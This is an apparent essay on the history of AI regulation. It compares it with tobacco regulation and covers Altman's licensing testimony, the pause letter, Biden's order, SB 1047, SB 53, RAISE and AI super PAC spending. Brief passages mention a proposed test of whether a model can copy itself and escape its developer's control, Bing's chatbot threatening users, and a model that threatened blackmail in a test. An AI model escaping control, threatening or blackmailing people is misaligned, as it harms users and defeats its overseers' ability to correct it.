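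Philip Morris's main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, fought the law. Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, mostly under the Marlboro brand, and the law made it harder for smaller companies to catch up by advertising and launching new products. Opponents nicknamed the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Reynolds and Lorillard challenged its marketing limits in court within months, and Philip Morris did not join them.

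Stigler would have predicted something close to this, because established products stayed on sale while new ones needed permission. A licensing rule that covered only new AI models would also favour companies with models already on the market, though probably not for long, since AI models go out of date much faster than cigarette brands.

Health groups nevertheless gained a good deal. They had been asking the FDA to regulate cigarettes since the late 1970s, and the agency could now regulate ingredients, marketing and new products, using fees paid by the industry. Some campaigners had feared much worse. In UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation enhance its image* (2005), Ruth Malone urged caution about any bill that Philip Morris liked, partly because the company's own research suggested that FDA regulation would lead people to think cigarettes could be safe. PR Watch's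 *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA regulation* argued that the proposed rules contained probably most of what the company wanted, and that the issue was splitting the anti-smoking movement. The movement did split, but the final law left out too many of the company's 2001 demands to count as most of what it wanted.

The FDA has had trouble using some of its new powers. A federal appeals court threw out its first set of picture warnings in 2012. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Adult smoking has roughly halved since 2009, but it was already falling, and higher taxes and the spread of e-cigarettes make it hard to say how much the Act contributed. The power to block new products has had the most visible effect. The FDA has rejected applications for millions of new products, nearly all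 of them e-cigarette products, while cigarettes that were on the market in February 2007 did not need an application.

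## The 2023 calls for licensing and what became of them

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI models. Philip Morris had also asked Congress for a regulator two decades earlier. Such a licence would be a binding limit on AI companies, step 4 on the scale. Senator Dick Durbin, who was used to companies telling Congress to stay out of the way, described Altman's message as "stop me before I innovate again". Congress held more hearings that year but has never passed a licensing law.

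### What Altman asked for

According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman opened by suggesting licensing and testing requirements for developing or releasing models above some capability threshold, so the rules would also have covered models that companies kept in-house.

Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three reforms they would impose if they were "queen or king for a day". According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said he would create an agency that licenses any project above a certain scale of capability and can take the licence away. He would set safety tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. He would also require audits by independent experts. When Kennedy asked who could run the agency, Altman offered to send some names.

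Several people at the hearing worried about regulatory capture. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who testified beside Altman, warned that heavy requirements could keep out small companies and achieve nothing else. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate, and that he would rather let injured people sue. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI, enforced mostly by existing agencies.

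Altman's terms don't look much like an attempt to shut out start-ups. He said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that smaller companies and open-source projects needed room. Marcus, who was not an ally of Altman, told the senators that Altman's fears seemed sincere. But the licence would have restricted OpenAI little at first, since Altman said it was meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2023.

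### A speed limit and a warning

Six days later Altman and two of his OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went further in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It was about AI far more capable than people in most fields, which they thought conceivable within ten years. They proposed that governments combine the leading projects into one, or that developers agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, but gave no figure for the limit. They also proposed that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, inspect and test any project above a threshold of capability or computing power.

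The companies later called this idea pacing, and Altman and Brockman returned to a similar one with their capability cap of November 2026. They did not want to halt the technology, and argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like worldwide surveillance, which might still fail.

On May 30 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The statement made it respectable for officials to discuss extinction, but it committed the signatories to nothing, and companies that signed could keep training larger models.

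### The pause letter

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, had made a much more concrete request. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules.

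Early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, according to Fortune (2023). The Decoder also listed the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from DeepMind. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The three people best placed to carry it out, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, did not sign.

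At the May hearing, Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for six months, but that he preferred safety tests and audits to a pause of fixed length. If everyone stopped for six months, he asked, what would they do then? The letter had proposed using the pause to develop the shared safety rules, though six months was not long for rivals to agree on them. Even Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he did not think a pause was realistic. Senator Cory Booker said "Nobody's pausing" and pointed out that no authority existed to enforce a pause.

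He was right about the industry as a whole. Google announced on May 10 that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it published results in which Gemini beat GPT-4 on most of the reported tests. For six months OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked, but for its own reasons. By November Altman was saying that work on GPT-5 had begun.

Musk signed the letter but also started a competing AI company. IndustryWeek reported that a state filing listed him as director of X.AI Corporation, founded on March 9, about two weeks before the letter's date. He had reportedly already bought thousands of processors for an AI project. When he launched the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but "it doesn't seem like that is realistic", so he had decided to build AI in what he considered a good way, according to NBC San Diego.

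xAI released its first model to a select group in November. Musk called it the best in existence in some important respects, as Fortune (2023) reported, but it scored below GPT-4 on xAI's own tests. So xAI did not strictly break the pause Musk had asked for, though it did add another competitor to the race. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer suggested that Musk's safety concerns sharpened whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). A lawyer for a rival would say so, but the dates support him. Musk conceded at the trial that xAI had a "very small market share", according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*.

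### Pledges, a framework and an executive order

On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test models internally and externally before release, protect them from theft and share information about their dangers. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market and included no penalty for breaking them.

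The Senate moved more slowly. In September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the May hearing, published an outline for an AI law in which an independent body would license the most advanced models. The outline is a step 2 result and the closest thing to a direct product of the hearing. Hawley had been openly sceptical of an agency in May. But Senator Peter Welch said at the same hearing that he had proposed a digital commission the year before, so the idea of a new regulator did not start with Altman.

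Days after the outline appeared, the Senate held two AI hearings on the eve of a closed forum with technology leaders, according to Miller's *Transcript* (2023). Congress did not turn the outline into law. Blumenthal had warned at the May hearing that even if Congress created ten agencies, the companies' scientists would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and expertise.

President Biden did not need Congress for the next step. His executive order of October 30, 2023 used a 1950 law on defence production to make companies tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also had to report how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. A common approximation shows what the threshold meant:

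training operations ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly a fifth of the threshold amount of computation, so the order, like Altman's licence, targeted later models. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full theoretical speed could reach the threshold in about 12 days.

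The order put a reporting rule in force, which is step 3, but it did not let the government refuse permission to train or release any model. The reporting rule could still have been useful later, because companies hold much of the evidence about what their models do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that wait for strong evidence before acting may never get it, so they should begin with rules that make companies look for risks and disclose them. One of its examples is Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in February 2023.

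It is hard to say how much the executives influenced the order. Its threshold based on computing power resembles a proposal in OpenAI's essay, but the pause letter had also asked governments to track large pools of computing power. The White House had called in Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft on May 4, before Altman testified, so it was already interested. The companies' willingness to accept some rules probably made the order easier to issue.

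### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

The executives' influence is easier to see in Britain. In March 2023 the British government published a plan for light regulation that said little about extinction. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on May 24, and the extinction statement appeared six days later. On June 7 Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. The government had already begun to act before the meeting, when Sunak set aside £100 million in April for a taskforce on advanced models, but the timing suggests that the executives helped change its priorities.

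The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain turned its taskforce into the first national AI safety institute, and the United States announced its own. Leading companies agreed that governments could test models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding, and neither institute could block a model's release.

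Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised during his campaign. The reporting rule had lasted less than 15 months. Four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with several times the computing power that would have triggered the rule. The US and UK AI safety institutes both continued under new names that dropped the word "safety".

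### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

While Altman was touring world capitals in 2023 calling for regulation, a Time investigation revealed OpenAI's earlier lobbying in Europe over the draft AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The investigation, Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), drew on documents that the European Commission had released under freedom of information rules.

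The draft imposed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including human oversight and traceability. In September 2022 OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that its general-purpose models did not belong in that category. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though it accepted that people could use the model for high-risk purposes. It asked officials to drop an amendment covering AI that produces text or images a person might mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for modest uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.

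The European Parliament's June 2023 version left out the amendment and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. It put lighter duties on "foundation models", a separate category that OpenAI supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, also a campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

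OpenAI told Time that policymakers had requested its comments, that the draft had changed a great deal since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. This defence has some merit, because GPT-3 was much weaker than the systems Altman wanted to license. A company can favour strict rules for dangerous models while opposing them for a tool that drafts job descriptions, and OpenAI's essay had drawn the same distinction. But Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the threat.

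The changes to the draft are better evidence of influence than anything that followed the Senate hearing, because they moved the text in the direction OpenAI had requested. But they can't be attributed to OpenAI alone, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, was stricter on the most powerful models than Parliament's version. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. From August 2026, the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. These rules are closer to licensing than anything Congress has passed, though developers do not need permission in advance.

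### Altman's return to the Senate

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to Congress for the first time since the licensing hearing. This hearing was about how to beat China, and he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow down American AI, according to Fortune (2025). When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be to winning the race, Altman said "disastrous". He favoured a single, light federal framework over different rules in each state.

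Altman had raised the same worry in 2023, when he told Welch that a badly designed agency could slow American companies while China pulled ahead. Cruz had also loaded the question by calling the system heavy-handed. Still, a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not use the occasion to argue for a better system. AI had become far more capable in those two years, which by his 2023 reasoning should have strengthened the case for licensing. The politics had also changed. Trump was in the White House, and Fortune described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

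### How far the calls got

The 2023 appeals got as far as step 3 in the United States, and stayed there only until January 2025. Altman and the other executives can take credit for much of the attention and some credit for the summit, but their appeals did not produce an American rule that could stop a model. Development did not measurably slow either. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models kept growing four- to fivefold a year.

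Altman's request for licensing might have failed however hard he pushed, since Congress has struggled to regulate any technology. But he was less persistent than Philip Morris, which campaigned for federal tobacco regulation for nine years. He gave the senators an outline rather than a draft bill, and within two years he was warning them against requiring government approval before AI models are released.

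## State laws on frontier AI, from California's SB 1047 to Illinois's SB 315

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI. The California and New York legislatures each passed a bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, but neither ban took effect.

### What SB 1047 would have done

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 (SB stands for Senate Bill). By June 2024, the state Senate had passed it by 32 votes to 1. At that point, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million in computing power (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Biden's executive order used the same threshold for operations.

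Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. From 2028, the developer would also need a certificate from an outside auditor accredited by a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

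If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could ask a court to order a full shutdown, including of training, or the deletion of the model's weights (the numbers set in training). Fines could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered.

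The auditor's certificate would have worked much like a licence, but a private firm would have issued it. No official had to approve a model, and the committee said the arrangement was not a licensing regime.

### Anthropic's amendments

In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) said it would support SB 1047 only if legislators made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state punish a company for an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might require the wrong ones. It had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

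Anthropic wanted companies to write their own safety plans and the state to step in only if a company had no plan, failed to follow its plan, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. A poor plan would make a company more likely to be held liable if a catastrophe happened. This approach would let companies experiment, but a lawsuit after a mass-casualty attack would come too late for the victims, and the damages might exceed what the company could pay.

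Wiener amended the bill in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsoring groups, lists the changes, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains the amended text.

| Provision | June 2024 | Anthropic's request | As passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Enforce before harm only if a catastrophe is imminent | Still banned, along with most in-house use |
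| Auditor's certificate before release | Required from 2028 | None | Gone, with annual audits from 2026 |
| Duty of the developer | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Consider the quality of the plan after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the plan |
| Shutdown or deletion by court order | Both named as remedies | Lock the weights away instead of deleting them | Neither named, but injunctions still possible |
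| Frontier Model Division | Created | Abolish it | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Cloud companies' checks on large customers | Required | Drop them | Required |

This is much better evidence of a company's influence than anything from the 2023 hearings, because several amendments closely follow Anthropic's letter. Anthropic was not solely responsible for the changes, though. Calvin said the amendments followed talks with academics and open-source developers as well as industry, and the letter had not asked for an end to the auditor's certificate.

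The final bill kept the ban on risky releases and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. It also banned any use of a risky model other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law, so a developer probably could not have used such a model in-house to build the next one. SB 1047 would therefore have reached step 4 on the scale. The ban would have been hard to enforce, because the developer would have made the first judgment about risk, and the attorney general would have had to learn of the danger and convince a court.

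### A qualified yes, an objection and a veto

On August 21, a week before the final votes, Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter about SB 1047, signed by Dario Amodei. He wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it. He described the amended bill as halfway between the original and what Anthropic had proposed. Among other things, he was still worried about the state's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, which was the main way the state could have stopped a model.

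OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affected national security. Wiener replied that the letter criticised none of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

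Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony. But the three federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, research computing and AI education, and none would have required a licence.

Elon Musk, by contrast, supported the bill, which would have applied to xAI too. On August 26 he posted that it was a tough call, but that California should probably pass it. The legislature did so within three days, but the bill had already gone through most of the legislative process, and Musk's post did not change its text.

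Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do. The first objection is hard to accept as stated, because a year later he signed a law that used the same computing threshold and applied most of its duties to even fewer companies.

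Anthropic had predicted that a narrower bill would win broader support. Wiener made substantial concessions, as the environmental groups in USCAP had done for the carbon cap, but the bill still failed.

### The attempt to bar state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans changed the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money, because Senate rules allow only budget matters in such a bill.

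Amodei opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay on June 5. He called for a national transparency standard and argued that states should be free to act until there was one. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* accused him of seeking rules that would shield Anthropic from competition. It also quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who said the real choice was between a federal law limited to transparency and intrusive state laws with audits, liability and even criminal penalties.

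The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Amodei's essay probably had little to do with it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected about three weeks before he did, and 17 Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders in late June. The governors had more influence with the Republicans who controlled the Senate than the head of an AI company. The key defector was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, who negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. She said it would let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives, whereas Amodei had written about weapons, cyberattacks and a model that threatened blackmail in a test.

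His essay may still have made it harder to present the moratorium as something the whole industry needed. DuPont had done something similar over ozone, but from a much stronger position in its industry.

### California's second attempt

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy on frontier AI, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also follow the plan, publish a safety summary when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers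 must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Even this bill lost some of its stronger provisions on the way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed changes made "to address opposition concerns":

- Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
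- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They made assessments of in-house risks confidential.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after legislators amended it. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that it was the first large AI company to do so. Newsom signed the bill that month, and it took effect in January 2026. The Senate had already passed an earlier version 37 to 0, so the endorsement probably mattered less for the vote than for Newsom, who could now point to a leading developer that wanted the law.

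Anthropic's influence is clearer in SB 53's design. As Anthropic proposed in 2024, companies write their own plans, the state punishes them for breaking or misrepresenting those plans, and the reporting deadline is 15 days. But SB 53 omits the liability rule that Anthropic called the core of its proposal. Amodei warned Newsom in 2024 that if a law required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak safety practices and risk little more than public disapproval. SB 53 adds a fine, but $1 million is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

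The revenue threshold also weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted to keep out newcomers. A start-up that trains a frontier model must publish basic information and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety plan until its revenue is very high.

### New York starts strong and Illinois adds audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required annual outside audits. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing nearly the whole text with SB 53's, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee developers, but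 not the ban.

In December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, Hochul signed the original bill on condition that legislators amend it. By then a super PAC with money from OpenAI's president was campaigning against Bores. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended law contains neither the release ban nor the audits.

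Wiener's concessions in California thus became Hochul's opening offer in New York. Anyone who accepts a weak first law in the hope of strengthening it later runs this risk. Illinois, however, shows that later strengthening is possible.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It follows the California and New York laws in most respects, but from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the company is following its own safety plan. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a redacted report. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market.

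| Law | Ban on risky release | Outside audits | Incident reports | Maximum penalty, first / later violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Annual, from 2026 | 72 hours | 10% / 30% of computing cost |
| SB 53 (in force 2026) | No | No | 15 days | $1 million / $1 million |
| RAISE, original text | Yes | Annual | 72 hours | $10 million / $30 million |
| RAISE, amended (in force 2027) | No | No | 72 hours | $1 million / $3 million |
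| SB 315 (in force 2027) | No | Annual, from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million / $3 million |

### OpenAI's conversion

By September 2026 OpenAI was presenting itself as a supporter of state regulation. Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had supported SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, as well as independent audits in a bill before the Massachusetts legislature. He urged states to keep acting until Congress did.

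The claim about the first two laws is generous, because OpenAI supported them in their final form, which is different from helping them pass. The official analysis of SB 53, written just before the legislature's final votes, lists Anthropic as the only frontier developer among the supporters. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the Trump administration to exempt AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. That August, Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to similar federal or European ones. OpenAI praised SB 53 after Newsom had signed it, and RAISE after Hochul had agreed to the weaker version.

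OpenAI's support for audits was a bigger change, since it had opposed SB 1047, which required them. Lehane still preferred a federal audit system, but said California could help set the rules in the meantime. He also endorsed four more California bills and conceded that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them in the past. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI could influence only Newsom's decision. He signed two in September, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The other two were SB 1119, on companion chatbots for children and teenagers, and AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Neither would limit the training or release of a frontier model.

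On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), two years after he vetoed tougher rules.

### Whether a state can delay a model

None of the three laws lets an official refuse permission to train or release a model because it is dangerous. A developer must publish its safety summary by the time it releases a model, but it doesn't have to wait between the two. Auditors in Illinois can report that a company broke its own rules, but they cannot stop the company from releasing a model.

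From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but it doesn't depend on how risky the model is, because the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. In Illinois, the penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company affected.

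The paperwork these laws require is also unlikely to slow developers. Leading developers were already publishing safety plans and test results, and Amodei had judged even SB 1047's heavier requirements feasible. Development did not visibly slow after SB 53 took effect. Five months later, Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling faster than in the earlier trend. This does not prove OpenAI's 2024 warning about the pace of innovation wrong, because that warning was about a much stronger bill.

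These laws come closest to slowing development by requiring companies to follow their own safety plans. Lehane wrote that OpenAI's plan requires it to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Under SB 53, a company that breaks such a promise can be fined up to $1 million. However, it can change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

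## Election money and lobbying budgets in the AI industry

State laws gave the AI industry a reason to spend on elections. In August 2025, while SB 53 was moving through California's legislature and New York's governor had yet to act on the RAISE Act, investors and executives launched the super PAC Leading the Future to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic later gave $40 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports stronger rules. Neither camp campaigned for slowing frontier AI, but their money could affect which legislators vote on any law to slow it.

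### Leading the Future and Public First Action

The political network Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker that draws on Federal Election Commission filings, lists $50 million from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One affiliate, Think Big, spends on Democratic primaries and candidates, and another, American Mission, spends on Republican ones. The network wants to prevent stricter regulation, chiefly through a federal law that overrides state laws (preemption), according to Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's tracker of election spending.

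Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake built up a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties.

In April 2026, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). FEC filings confirm only part of this. In July, Citation Needed counted $75.8 million raised by the network's three main super PACs, of which they had spent $24.7 million. Another affiliate, Build American AI, is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check the full total.

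Public First Action is also a non-profit with affiliated super PACs. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network to counter Leading the Future. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in late July (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, *New York Post*). When Anthropic announced the first gift, it listed transparency, export controls on chips, and narrow rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks among the causes it wanted to support, but did not mention slowing AI development.

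It is unclear how much of Anthropic's money went into elections. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending its donations on elections, while Earle reports that the group passed $3 million to a PAC supporting a congressional candidate. Both reports may be right if the $3 million came from other donors or the restriction covered only one of Anthropic's gifts. Even a gift restricted to other purposes lets a group spend more of its remaining money on elections.

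AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to such groups ahead of the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Brockman's part in this is in tension with the cap on AI capability that he and Altman proposed in November 2026. Congress would have to pass any national cap, and the network he helped fund campaigns against congressional candidates who favour stronger oversight. Opposing only state laws would be consistent with wanting limits set by companies or the federal government.

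### The New York primary

The two camps fought hardest over the Democratic primary for retiring Representative Jerry Nadler's seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made its top target Alex Bores, a candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly.

Its advertisements said little about AI policy. Bores had worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration agency ICE. One early advertisement said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE. Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract, and he sent Think Big a letter demanding that it stop making "false and defamatory statements", City & State (2026) reported. The group did not stop. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

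By June, Think Big was telling viewers that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores. Fortune (2026) reported that an advertisement supporting Bores used a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC trying to destroy him with money from Trump's biggest donors. Both sides seem to have concluded that Democratic voters cared more about Trump and corporate money than about the details of AI regulation.

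Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups supporting him, including Anthropic-linked super PACs and one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $18–19 million. On June 23 Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

Lasher had other advantages. Nadler and Governor Hochul endorsed him, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* says he has a long history in Democratic politics. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into supporting him. Together with the $8 million spent against Bores, this made outside spending on the two sides about equal. Rogelberg says Lasher was expected to win.

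A swing of just over two points from Lasher to Bores would have reversed the result, so the attacks could have decided the race. But without them, Bores would probably have had less help too. A spokesperson for one group backing him told The New Republic (*The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*) that it had joined the race because candidates who support AI safeguards "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech". The attacks also made Bores nationally known, so it's hard to say whether Leading the Future's campaign cost him votes on balance.

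Leading the Future spent $8 million on the race, but the district still chose a supporter of AI regulation. The winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores. He also told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

The spending may have been meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Public First Action wanted to show that such people would have support. If legislators drop a bill because they fear an expensive primary, the public may never learn of it, so the New York result can't show whether the threat worked. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*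 (2026) judged that future candidates would not necessarily avoid AI safety.

### The November results

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores's race, according to Sledge. They were far more cautious in the general election, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the same analysis.

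Research on campaigns offers one reason to concentrate on primaries. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reviewed field experiments and found that canvassing, mail and similar contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters follow their party. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so advertising is more likely to change minds. Another reason, Sledge's sources suggest, is that the industry had become too unpopular to be a welcome ally.

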